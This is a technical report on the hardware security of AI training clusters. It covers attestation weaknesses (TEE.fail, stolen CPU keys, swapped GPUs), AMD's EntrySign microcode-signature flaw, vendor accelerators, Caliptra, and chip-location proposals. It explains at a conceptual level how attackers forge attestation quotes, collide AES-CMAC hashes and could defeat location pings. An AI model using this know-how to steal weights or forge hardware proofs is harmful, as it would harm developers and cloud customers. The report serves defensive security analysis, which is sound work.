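With TDISP, the standard by which a CVM checks and accepts a device before sharing private memory with it, the CVM would send its data over an encrypted connection to the same GPU it had checked. A report from a GPU in another building would then be useless, because that GPU wouldn't be at the other end of the connection.

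But the customer still learns about the CVM from the CPU's quote. An attacker with a stolen CPU key could claim that a CVM had accepted a GPU through TDISP when neither the CVM nor the connection existed. TDISP also doesn't change the CPU's memory encryption, so it wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the key.

#### Proof of Cloud

Proof of Cloud is a group of methods for showing that a CPU is in a known data centre. A customer uses them to reject quotes from CPUs that could have been in an attacker's home, but they don't make the key harder to extract.

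Google offers the simplest version, a published registry of its own machines. Every Intel quote comes with a certificate that contains an identifier for the physical machine. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, each machine's registry entry gives its location and the date when Google last renewed its attestation certificates. If someone extracts a key from a server in a basement, quotes signed with that key carry the server's identifier, which isn't in the registry. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added a check against the registry to its verification library.

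Intel has proposed a version that any data-centre owner could use. The owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier compares the machine's identifier with the one in the quote. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft from July, sets out the format. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so statements about the old one no longer apply.

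The weak point is that a server can leave the building. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* warns that a stolen server keeps its identifier until someone resets it, and that a dishonest owner could sell a server without a reset. Intel's software makes the statements valid for five years by default, so a verifier could keep trusting a stolen server for years. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

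In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) also check the software that manages the server. Their method uses the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records the software the machine starts. The CVM includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its quote, and the verifier compares the CPU's and the TPM's records of the start-up. They built the method on Google Cloud with Intel CPUs. AMD's CPUs currently lack some of the measurements it needs.

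An attacker with a stolen key could fill in the field of the CPU's quote that links it to the TPM. They might rent a genuine cloud server and name its TPM in a forged quote. It would therefore be sensible to check the CPU's own identifier against the provider's list as well.

An alliance of blockchain companies uses human witnesses instead. At its first ceremony, five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb passed the checks, according to zkVerify (2025). The Ritual engineer notes in the post that the method doesn't scale because someone must verify every CPU. A training cluster has thousands of CPUs, and its operator regularly replaces some of them.

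All these methods rely on the data centre's guards and its owner's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. This is plausible for a large provider with many customers, but less so for a small one hosting a frontier model's weights.

A secure building also doesn't rule out software attacks that steal attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker could extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server CPU without touching the hardware.

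### Training on owned and rented hardware

TEE.fail changes little for a developer that trains on its own servers in ordinary mode, because such a developer doesn't rely on the CPU's quote.

A borrowed report could still hide a swapped GPU from a developer that attests its GPUs in ordinary mode. To prevent this, the developer can record which GPU identity key belongs in each server and reject reports from any other GPU. The intruder would then have to keep the original GPU running somewhere to answer the requests.

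A developer that uses confidential mode on its own servers usually wants to keep its administrators away from the weights. The attacker in this case would be an employee or contractor who can both physically open a server and control its operating system. After stealing a CPU key, that person could make a computer outside the cluster look like a trusted server and request the weights.

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only specific CPUs that are known to be in secure places. A developer can do this more easily than a cloud customer, because it knows which CPUs it bought. But a report signed with a key stolen from an approved CPU would still pass. The developer should therefore remove a server's CPUs from the approved list when the server goes out for repair or goes offline without explanation, and should release weights only to machines on its internal network.

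Renting from a large cloud company is similar, except that the customer depends on the company's guards and records. The attack is hard to carry out unnoticed there, because an intruder would have to get the equipment past the guards, install it in a working server and collect the results. Google's check helps confirm that the CPU is where the contract says it is, although the registry lists host machines and not GPUs.

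Renting from a stranger is much riskier, because the owner can work on the server in private for as long as necessary. Attestation alone can't protect weights on such a server, whatever the GPU's report contains.

After the disclosure, Phala told customers that they didn't need to do anything because its own servers are in guarded data centres. That reassurance doesn't cover other people who run dstack on their own machines. Phala (2025) also conceded that attestation proves what is running, but not where it is running or who has physical access to the hardware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could join or started to do so afterwards.

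A customer can detect false results by having several independent server owners run the same calculation and comparing their results. A single honest owner is enough to expose a false result. But this makes the weights less secure, because every owner whose server holds a full copy could steal them.

Attestation is also weak when a developer has to prove something to outsiders about training on its own hardware, because the suspected cheat owns the machines and has unlimited physical access to them. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large generative models on H100s, explicitly excludes attacks that use memory interposers or swapped GPUs. An outsider who wanted to rely on such proofs would need some independent control over the building, such as inspectors or seals on the servers.

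## AMD's microcode signature flaw and the security of its Instinct accelerators

In February 2025, Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's processors that let an administrator load microcode AMD had never signed. The attack needed only software, whereas the TEE.fail researchers had to open a server to steal its CPU's key. Microcode is the patchable code that defines how a CPU's instructions behave, so anyone who controls it can change what a program does without modifying the program itself.

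AMD's server CPUs often host Nvidia GPUs, so the flaw affects how far customers can trust an attested Nvidia GPU. AMD also makes its own AI accelerators, the Instinct series, and the flaw raises the question of how AMD checks their firmware.

### An authentication code in place of a hash

AMD repairs CPUs after sale by releasing microcode patches, which the motherboard's start-up firmware (the BIOS) or the operating system loads at each start. Every patch comes with an RSA public key and a signature, and the CPU makes two checks:

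1. It hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash of AMD's genuine key.
2. It hashes the patch and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

The design is sensible as long as nobody can find a second key or a second patch with the same hash. AMD, however, used AES-CMAC, which is an authentication code and not a hash function. CMAC works through a file block by block:

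*new state* = E(*key*, *old state* ⊕ *next block*)

Here E is AES encryption and ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The last block gets extra processing. The result is unpredictable without the key, but anyone who has the key can calculate every intermediate state and compensate for any change they make, so that two different files produce the same result. A proper hash function such as SHA-256 has no key that could leak.

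All CPUs that accept the same patch need the same CMAC key, so one leak compromises them all. According to Google's account, quoted in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), the researchers recognized the key from an old Zen 1 chip as an example key from a public NIST document. AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. With the key, the researchers made new public keys that had the same hash as AMD's, and a patch that shared a signature with something AMD had signed.

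Using a secret key instead of the example key probably wouldn't have prevented the flaw. Solar Designer argued that Google's team seemed to have the key before they noticed where it came from, so any other fixed key would have led to the same result.

Nvidia's Falcon had relied on a shared secret for the signature itself, while AMD used proper public-key signatures but computed the hash they signed with a shared secret key. A datasheet that lists RSA signatures therefore doesn't establish that a firmware check is sound.

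### Affected processors and required access

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. A cloud customer normally lacks these rights, but the cloud company has them, and so does an intruder who has taken over the host. SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines (CVMs), is supposed to keep both out. For this reason, AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 and warned that a CVM could lose its confidentiality and integrity.

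| Server CPUs | Generation | Fix released to manufacturers | Minimum SEV firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7001 (Naples) | Zen 1 | December 13, 2024 | None listed |
| EPYC 7002 (Rome) | Zen 2 | December 13, 2024 | None listed |
| EPYC 7003 (Milan) | Zen 3 | December 13, 2024 | 1.55.29 |
| EPYC 9004 (Genoa) | Zen 4 | December 16, 2024 | 1.55.40 |
| EPYC 9005 (Turin) | Zen 5 | Planned for April 2025 | 1.55.59 |

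AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors on April 7, 2025, two months after the first announcement. A second CVE entry, with a severity score of 6.4, covers the same weakness on ordinary machines, including desktops and laptops. An attacker who already has administrator access to such a machine would gain mainly stealth. The attacker would also have to reload the microcode patch at every start, because a CPU loses it when it powers off.

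In its second bulletin, reproduced in MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks.

Google had reported the flaw on September 25, 2024, and delayed its announcement for 131 days so that manufacturers could distribute the fix. In January 2025, before the announcement, the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy noticed that Asus had mentioned the fix on the support page for a gaming motherboard. He complained that this was the first time he had been allowed to see the patch for a flaw his team had found.

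### Why the repair needs a new BIOS

AMD replaced CMAC with a custom hash function. The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the CPU die, now updates the signature check before the main cores can try to load a patch. This has to happen very early in start-up, so owners need a new BIOS from their server or motherboard manufacturer.

An operating system update alone doesn't fix the signature flaw on a machine with an old BIOS. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), such a machine can't load microcode in the new format, and the last release it can use dates from October 27, 2025. It also misses every microcode fix since then. Operators of large clusters therefore have a strong reason to track BIOS versions as carefully as GPU firmware.

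Linux added its own defence in version 6.14, loading an AMD microcode patch only if the patch's SHA-256 hash is on a list in the kernel. This stops an attacker who can replace the patch file but not the kernel. A hostile cloud company can get around it by running a different kernel.

### A random number that was always 4

Google's public demonstration used a test patch to make RDRAND, the instruction that programs use to get a random number from the CPU, return 4 every time. Programs build encryption keys from random numbers, and an attacker can work out a key built from a known number.

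RDRAND also sets a flag that indicates whether the number is valid, and as a safeguard, the researchers made the test patch mark every 4 as invalid. Programs that ignore the flag would accept the 4 without noticing the error, but correctly written software checks the flag and rejects the number. According to Solar Designer's copy of the advisory, nobody could therefore use this patch to break a correctly functioning CVM.

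Someone who can write arbitrary microcode should be able to leave out the safeguard easily. A bug in Zen 5 had much the same effect. According to AMD, the related instruction RDSEED returned 0 too often and reported success. A program that checked the success flag would still have accepted the bad value. The bug affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of RDSEED but not the 64-bit form.

Random numbers are only one example. In *EntrySign*, a 2025 conference talk, Nspace and spq describe changing the behaviour of CPU instructions on every generation from Zen to Zen 5. GPUs do most of the arithmetic in a training run, so false results from the CPU would probably do less damage to the model's calculations than to tasks the CPU handles, such as preparing training data, encrypting traffic and comparing hashes. A patch that made one particular comparison succeed could defeat a check without affecting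 anything else.

### What a compromised CPU does to the verdict on a GPU

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* requires a CPU with AMD's SEV-SNP for confidential computing on an H100, though NVIDIA later added support for Intel's equivalent. The driver that fetches the GPU's attestation report runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so it also depends on the CPU.

If the host has loaded forged microcode, the GPU still runs genuine firmware and signs a true report. But the program that checks the report runs on the compromised CPU, which could make it accept a report it should reject. The host could also read the session keys in the driver's memory, or make them predictable by interfering with the random numbers used to generate them. These risks are inferred from the design, because Google didn't test an attack on a GPU.

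Checking the GPU's report on another computer would give a correct result for the firmware, because the compromised CPU can't forge the GPU's signature. But the model's weights still pass through the CVM on their way to the GPU, and the host could copy them there.

Like TEE.fail, EntrySign changes little for a developer that uses its GPUs in ordinary mode and checks their reports on a separate machine.

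### How attestation shows whether the fix is installed

A customer can't inspect the host's BIOS but can ask for the CPU's attestation report, which the AMD Secure Processor produces. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes this processor as a small Arm controller that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. The processor creates the encryption key for each CVM and signs reports with a key derived from the chip's fuses. Software on the main cores can't read its internal state, so forged microcode shouldn't be able to sign a false report directly.

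The attestation report includes security version numbers. AMD's bulletin gives the minimum for the SEV-SNP firmware as 24 on Milan and 23 on Genoa. As with an outdated VBIOS, the report from an unpatched host still has a valid signature, so the customer's verifier has to enforce the minimum.

The check is weakest on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, because the known software attack on its attestation secret would also let an attacker forge the version number.

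An operator who follows the sample in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* could set the wrong minimum firmware version. The sample entry for CPU firmware and microcode is "SNP firmware 1.55+". All three of AMD's fixed versions begin with 1.55, so that rule could also allow versions from before the fix. The sample also labels its EPYC 9555 processors as Genoa, but the model number belongs to the newer 9005 series, which needs at least 1.55.59.

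### What AMD documents about Instinct

AMD's public material on Instinct names many security features but explains few of them.

The Linux kernel's documentation for AMD's graphics driver describes a security processor inside the GPU that validates firmware and loads it onto the chip's other processors. The FSP in Nvidia's GPUs has a similar job. *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), by AMD security architect Nathan Nadarajah, also mentions a root of trust in the silicon. The MI300 series was AMD's main AI accelerator line at the time. Nadarajah said Instinct accelerators were "advancing GPU confidential computing capabilities". That wording does not establish whether customers could already use them.

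For the MI350 series, launched in 2025, AMD lists Device Secure Boot, Secure Update and Recovery, protection for the links between GPUs, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation". Under DICE, an industry standard, a device derives its keys from a secret in the chip and a hash of its first firmware, much as an H100 derives its attestation key.

In a May brochure, AMD (2026) recommends pairing the MI350P, a version on a standard expansion card, with EPYC 9005 CPUs for confidential computing. The brochure doesn't explain how the GPU keeps the host out of its memory, or how the CVM checks the GPU before using it. The recommended CPUs are from the Zen 5 generation, which AMD added late to the EntrySign bulletin, so a buyer should confirm that the CPUs have the fix.

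The newest product is Helios, a rack design with 72 MI455X GPUs. AMD expected customers to deploy it in volume in the second half of 2026. AMD's July 2026 brochure adds memory encryption, encryption on all links and "runtime attestation", while AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* promises "continuous attestation at every layer". Neither defines what the GPU measures or how often. If AMD means that the GPU remeasures its firmware while running, these checks could detect some changes that a start-up measurement misses. AMD's main product page for the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X, doesn't mention secure boot or attestation.

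None of these documents mentions rollback protection or names the signature method or hash function. Nothing suggests that Instinct GPUs repeat the CMAC mistake, but customers can't rule it out from what AMD has published.

AMD has been more specific about a less important product, the Alveo MA35D video card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, the chip company AMD bought in 2022, lists the SPDM commands that the card supports, including one that returns firmware measurements. The list has no command for fetching a certificate, so the card may not be able to prove its identity this way. The Instinct brochures don't mention SPDM.

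AMD also documents the CPU's side of a future direct connection. An AMD white paper describes SEV Trusted I/O, the company's implementation of the TDISP standard. AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) was still a "Technical Preview" in July 2025, and it doesn't establish which Instinct GPUs support the GPU's side of the connection.

### How this compares with Nvidia

| | Nvidia, Hopper and later | AMD Instinct |
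|---|---|---|
| Start-up sequence | Linux developers describe it step by step | Role of the security processor described, but no public sequence |
| Signature method | 3,072-bit RSA with SHA-384 | Not stated |
| Rollback protection | Some downgrade limits, enforcement unclear | Not stated |
| Attestation | Public tools and a list of checks | Features named, no public procedure |
| Reference measurements | Available from an online service | None mentioned |
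| Confidential computing | Documented modes since the H100 | Advertised for the MI350P, without details of the isolation |

Outsiders have much less documentation to work from for AMD's Instinct accelerators than for Nvidia's GPUs, even though *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) calls Nvidia's disclosures "fragmented and incomplete".

Instinct accelerators may be better protected than their public documentation shows. AMD marked its SEV-TIO specification for distribution under a non-disclosure agreement, and a company buying thousands of GPUs can probably get similar documents on Instinct. Nadarajah also said AMD submits its hardware and firmware to outside reviewers through the S.A.F.E. programme of the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. A buyer could ask for those reviews and for a demonstration that the GPU rejects an old but validly signed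 firmware image.

### Published flaws in Instinct

EntrySign affected one Instinct accelerator, the MI300A, which combines Zen CPU cores and a GPU in one package. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-36347* (2025) lists it among 46 affected product lines, with a fix in firmware package 1.0.0.8. An administrator could load forged microcode onto the MI300A's CPU cores, which share memory with its GPU. The MI300X, which has no CPU cores, isn't on the list.

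A bulletin from AMD (2026) lists the MI300A as affected by another flaw, CVE-2024-36315, which also affects EPYC CPUs and which AMD fixed in December 2024. Both flaws concern the CPU side of the chip. AMD reports flaws in its graphics drivers and GPU firmware in separate bulletins, so these two are not a complete list for Instinct.

Comparing the number of published flaws at AMD and Nvidia would be misleading. Hobbyists spent years studying Nvidia's Falcon because it restricted what they could do with their own consoles and graphics cards. Few people outside AMD have had a similar reason, or enough documentation, to study an Instinct GPU.

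## Accelerators from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and open designs for the root of trust

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained hidden functions. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower variant of the H100, to comply with US export limits. Signatures and attestation help a customer detect tampering by outsiders, but the regulator suspected Nvidia itself, which signs the firmware and publishes the reference measurements.

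### The H20 dispute

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, suspected that Nvidia's H20 chip could report its location and be disabled remotely. It claimed to have information about a back door and demanded documents from Nvidia, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The regulator's public statement cited American experts and calls in Congress for location tracking, but gave no technical evidence.

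About a week later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a built-in shut-off would give hackers a single point to attack, and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government proposed in 1993 with a built-in way for the police to decrypt messages. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way to use Clipper's encryption while defeating the police access.

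Outsiders had no way to settle the dispute. A shut-off function that Nvidia had added itself would pass every check, because a signature shows who approved the firmware, not what it does. A regulator with enough time might find a back door by studying the chip, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none existed.

A customer can still make a hidden remote shut-off harder to trigger by keeping the cluster off the internet, because the shut-off needs a signal. Disconnecting the cluster wouldn't stop a hidden function triggered by a certain date or by the next driver update.

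### Proposals for checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress wanted Nvidia to add the functions that China's regulator feared. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed.

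The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is more cautious. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excluded consumer hardware, didn't require kill switches and barred mechanisms that would weaken a chip's security. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections and "pings" that measure how far away a chip is.

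A ping could work like this. A trusted server in a known place sends the GPU a nonce, the GPU signs it with its identity key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

*greatest distance in km* ≈ 200 × (*round trip in ms* − *signing time in ms*) / 2.

Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Singapore. If a server there gets the GPU's reply after 4 milliseconds, excluding signing time, the GPU is within about 400 kilometres. A reply from Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the GPU appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer because the reply can't be made to travel faster.

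If the signing time varied unpredictably by 20 milliseconds, the estimate could be off by 2,000 kilometres. The method fails if somebody extracts the GPU's key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a GPU in Shanghai.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement.

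The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' copy of the legislative record, *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report republished by Senator Banks' office, said in July that the Senate would add the Act to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still considering the Act in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

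Nvidia's position has changed since the H20 dispute. In August 2025, it urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware tracking (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialize in GPU rental to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

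Reber's post distinguished back doors from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. Customers install Fleet Intelligence knowingly, but it will no longer be optional for these cloud companies. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of those Nvidia has sold. The announcement doesn't explain how Fleet Intelligence determines a GPU's location. The software can't attest Hopper GPUs such as the H100, so the evidence of their identity may be weaker than for Blackwell GPUs.

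Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could implement the bill's measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the measures "potentially infeasible". The article is a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, and it also refers to Huang's resignation, although he was still chief executive at the end of November.

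Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A chip could enforce this by extending secure boot to require a recently signed licence before starting. But whoever held the licence-signing key could then stop whole clusters by withholding licences, which is the kind of single point of failure Reber warned about.

### Google's TPUs

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Each company signs the firmware, owns the servers and employs the technicians, so a customer who distrusts the company has no one else to vouch for the firmware. This problem also affects frontier developers such as Anthropic, which trains its models on chips from both Google and Amazon.

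Google's accelerator is the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The best-documented part of its security is Titan, a chip Google introduced in 2017 to protect server start-up. Titan's boot ROM verifies the chip's own firmware. Titan then holds the server's main processor in reset while it checks the start-up firmware, and releases the processor only if the check succeeds. Google records a unique key for every Titan at manufacture, and the chip uses this key to prove a machine's identity to Google's internal systems.

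Google can therefore verify its own machines remotely. But its public descriptions of Titan mostly cover servers and don't explain which processors inside a TPU run firmware or how they check it. Google also tracks the location of its TPUs to protect against theft, according to two Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

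Google has offered outsiders some attestation of machines with TPUs. Its Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs for phone features. The phone checks the servers' attestation before it sends any data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system for Google and found problems in the attestation implementation, including some that could make the service unavailable.

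Google supplies both the phone's software and the servers for this service. A company that rents TPUs for training doesn't appear to have a public procedure for attesting the TPUs' firmware, though it would have one for an H100.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's Trainium accelerators run in servers built around Nitro, a set of cards and chips that Amazon developed to manage its cloud servers. A security chip on the motherboard holds the server's main processor in reset while the Nitro controller starts and checks the motherboard's firmware. The controller then lets the processor start. According to Amazon, its employees have no way to log in to these servers and read customers' data. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would contradict this claim.

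In 2025 Amazon introduced attestation for its rented virtual machines, including those with accelerators, which lets customers check part of the system themselves. The customer builds an operating-system image and records its hashes, and Nitro later signs a report of the software the virtual machine started. A service that holds the customer's encryption keys can be set to release them only if the report matches the hashes.

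This protects against someone altering the customer's software. The report doesn't show which firmware the Trainium chips run, and Amazon doesn't appear to publish reference measurements for it. Amazon also signs the report, so it is good evidence only if the customer already trusts Nitro.

In 2024 Amazon announced plans to let customers send data to Trainium2 chips over an encrypted path. The chip would have to prove its identity, since otherwise the customer could be encrypting data for the wrong device. Amazon hasn't published enough about that proof for outsiders to evaluate it.

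### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft introduced its first Maia accelerator in 2023 and the Maia 200 in January 2026, and uses both mainly for its own AI services. It has published less about Maia's start-up checks than about the chip's speed. It has disclosed that the first Maia can encrypt traffic between accelerators, which it described as useful for confidential computing.

Microsoft has disclosed more about the servers around its chips than about the chips themselves. It contributed Project Cerberus to the Open Compute Project (OCP), a design for a separate security chip that checks the firmware of a motherboard and its attached devices. The design doesn't establish which of these checks Microsoft's Maia accelerator uses.

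| Accelerator | Documented start-up checks | What an outside customer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Titan checks the server's firmware | Servers for one Google service, through the phone's software |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro checks the server's firmware | The customer's own software image |
| Microsoft Maia | Little about the chip itself | No public procedure found |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft may check their accelerators thoroughly in private. A customer can ask for details under a confidentiality agreement, but would still have to rely on the company's description.

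### How Caliptra builds a device's identity

Caliptra is a shared root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing through OCP in 2022. It is a block of circuitry, with a boot ROM and firmware, that a company can include in its own chip. The design and code are public. The CHIPS Alliance, the open-source group that maintains the code, lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs among the intended chips on its *Caliptra* page. According to slides from the Hot Chips (2023) conference, the reason for sharing one design was that the industry had many different roots of trust, with "many deficiencies".

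Each chip contains a unique device secret (UDS), stored in scrambled form in its fuses. After a full power-up, Caliptra uses the secret to create a series of keys, following the DICE standard:

1. The boot ROM derives a first value from the device secret and uses it to generate the chip's permanent identity key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for this key.
2. The boot ROM combines the first value with random data that the chip's owner can add after delivery. The result gives a second identity key.
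3. The boot ROM verifies the next program, the First Mutable Code (FMC), and mixes its measurement into a third value. (Nvidia helped to develop Caliptra, so this is further evidence for what "FMC" stands for in its GPUs.)
4. The FMC does the same for the runtime firmware, which answers attestation requests.

In symbols, with KDF for a function that derives one secret from others:

*v*₁ = KDF(*device secret*)

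*v*₂ = KDF(*v*₁, *owner's random data*)

*v*₃ = KDF(*v*₂, *measurement of FMC*)

*v*₄ = KDF(*v*₃, *measurement of runtime firmware*)

Each value produces a key pair, and the key from one step signs the certificate for the next. Changing the FMC changes *v*₃ and *v*₄, so altered firmware gets different keys, as on the H100. Caliptra also keeps its secrets in a hardware vault, where firmware can use them in calculations but can't read them.

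The owner's random data protects against a factory that kept a copy of the device secret. A thief with only that copy could calculate *v*₁ but not *v*₂. The thief could still use the first key to certify a false second key, so the owner has to record the genuine second key and accept only that one.

Caliptra also lets two parties control which firmware runs. The vendor signs Caliptra's firmware, and the owner can require its own signature as well. A thief with the vendor's key would then also need the owner's key to get firmware accepted. A cloud company could use this to reject a vendor update it hadn't reviewed. Version numbers in the fuses protect against rollback to older firmware.

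### Who measures the rest of the chip

In the basic arrangement, the surrounding chip gives Caliptra the information it needs about the firmware running on the chip's other processors. The main CHIPS Alliance specification requires the chip to measure the code and settings it starts and to send the results to Caliptra, which stores them and signs reports of them. According to CHIPS Alliance slides (2025), the chip's own root of trust starts at the same time as Caliptra and supplies these measurements.

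The vendor may keep that other root of trust closed. If that root of trust sent Caliptra the hash of a genuine program and then started a different one, Caliptra would sign a false report even if its own code had no flaw. Version 2 of Caliptra offers a larger subsystem that can also handle firmware updates and recovery, so a chip that uses it can do more of its start-up with open code.

Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware without a full power-up. It has one set of registers that describes the current firmware and another that accumulates the measurements of everything loaded since the last full power-up. If an attacker installed vulnerable firmware and later restored the current version, only the second set would show evidence of the change. A full power cycle clears both sets, so an operator should check them before restarting a suspicious machine.

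### Signatures that quantum computers can't forge

An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could calculate a private RSA key from the public one and use it to sign malicious firmware. Nobody is known to have such a computer. But a boot ROM can't be updated to support a new signature method after manufacture, and an accelerator can stay in service for many years.

Caliptra 2 requires two signatures on its firmware, a conventional one and one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker has to forge both. For the second, vendors can use ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024, or LMS, which depends only on a hash function. LMS is simpler, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures, and signing twice with the same part of a key can allow forgery. At the security level Caliptra uses, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for the RSA signatures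 on Hopper's firmware.

Caliptra includes a hardware unit, Adams Bridge, for these calculations. Microsoft reports that the version in Caliptra 2.1 also supports ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way to agree on encryption keys, and has protections against attackers who learn secrets from power use or timing. For model weights, quantum-resistant key agreement is more urgent than quantum-resistant signatures, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Attackers can't use a quantum computer to forge firmware signatures until a capable one exists.

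### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

Accelerators that contain Caliptra are hard to identify. AMD said in 2024 that it planned to include Caliptra in products from 2026. The project lists the types of chip Caliptra was designed for, but there doesn't appear to be a public list of AI accelerators on sale that use it. Support for DICE doesn't show that a device contains Caliptra, because DICE is a separate standard that many devices use without it.

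A company can participate in Caliptra without using the design in its current chips. Nvidia helped develop Caliptra, but public accounts of Hopper and Blackwell describe Nvidia's own security processor. Buyers should ask which version of Caliptra a chip contains, whether it includes the larger subsystem, and which component measures the other firmware.

### Paying outsiders to read closed firmware

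Companies that don't want to publish their firmware can use S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), the OCP review programme that AMD takes part in. Microsoft and Google helped launch it in 2023. The device maker chooses an OCP-approved review company and gives it the source code. The reviewer looks for flaws, the maker fixes them, and the reviewer publishes a short signed report with the scope of the review, any remaining flaws and the hash of the firmware.

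Customers can compare the hash of the reviewed version with the hash in a device's attestation report to learn whether the device is running that version. Without this check, a vendor could submit a carefully written version for review and ship a different one.

The device maker pays for the review and helps set its scope, and the full findings may stay private. Each review also covers only one version of the firmware, which can change every few months. A team looking for accidental mistakes might miss a back door that the vendor had disguised as a mistake. S.A.F.E. would still have been a reasonable response to the H20 dispute if both governments could have agreed on a reviewer.

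### Graphcore's published design

Graphcore, a British AI chip company, came unusually close to letting outsiders evaluate a complete design. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, a 2023 USENIX ATC paper by Vaswani, Volos, Fournet and colleagues from Microsoft and Graphcore, describes the design. The team had built experimental support for it into Graphcore's GC200 chip.

A hardware root of trust gave the accelerator an identity and signed its attestation reports. Several organizations could encrypt their training data and release the keys only after checking a report. The accelerator decrypted the data itself, so the host's CPU never needed access to it and the design didn't need a confidential virtual machine. An attacker with the CPU keys stolen in TEE.fail would have gained little.

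The GC200 also differs from a GPU in ways that made it easier to protect. It has about 900 megabytes of working memory on the chip itself, so an interposer on a memory module couldn't read the data stored there. Graphcore's compiler plans data transfers before the program starts, so the chip can detect encrypted blocks that the host has replayed or reordered. On a development board, the protection slowed standard training workloads by less than 5%.

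Those workloads were much smaller than a frontier training run, and a large model wouldn't fit in 900 megabytes. The design doesn't seem to have become a regular product feature. Graphcore struggled to compete with Nvidia, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2024.

### Openness and secrecy

Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, and try to keep only the keys secret. The failures of Nvidia's Falcon and AMD's microcode check support this view. If AMD had published its source code, for instance, a reader could have recognized the example key years before Google's researchers did.

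The vendors also have reasonable arguments for secrecy. Firmware can reveal how a chip achieves its performance, and it may include code that the vendor licensed from others and can't publish. Publishing source code would help attackers, as the Lapsus$ theft may have done. A vendor that published everything at once would probably expose flaws faster than it could fix them, and some of those flaws would be in boot ROMs, which it can't fix.

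This is a stronger argument for keeping old firmware closed than for building new roots of trust in secret. A root of trust is small, needs few trade secrets and is hard to repair later, so it gains the most from early review. Developers can publish it before any chip depends on it. For example, NCC Group examined Caliptra in 2023, while the first version was still in development, and published its report.

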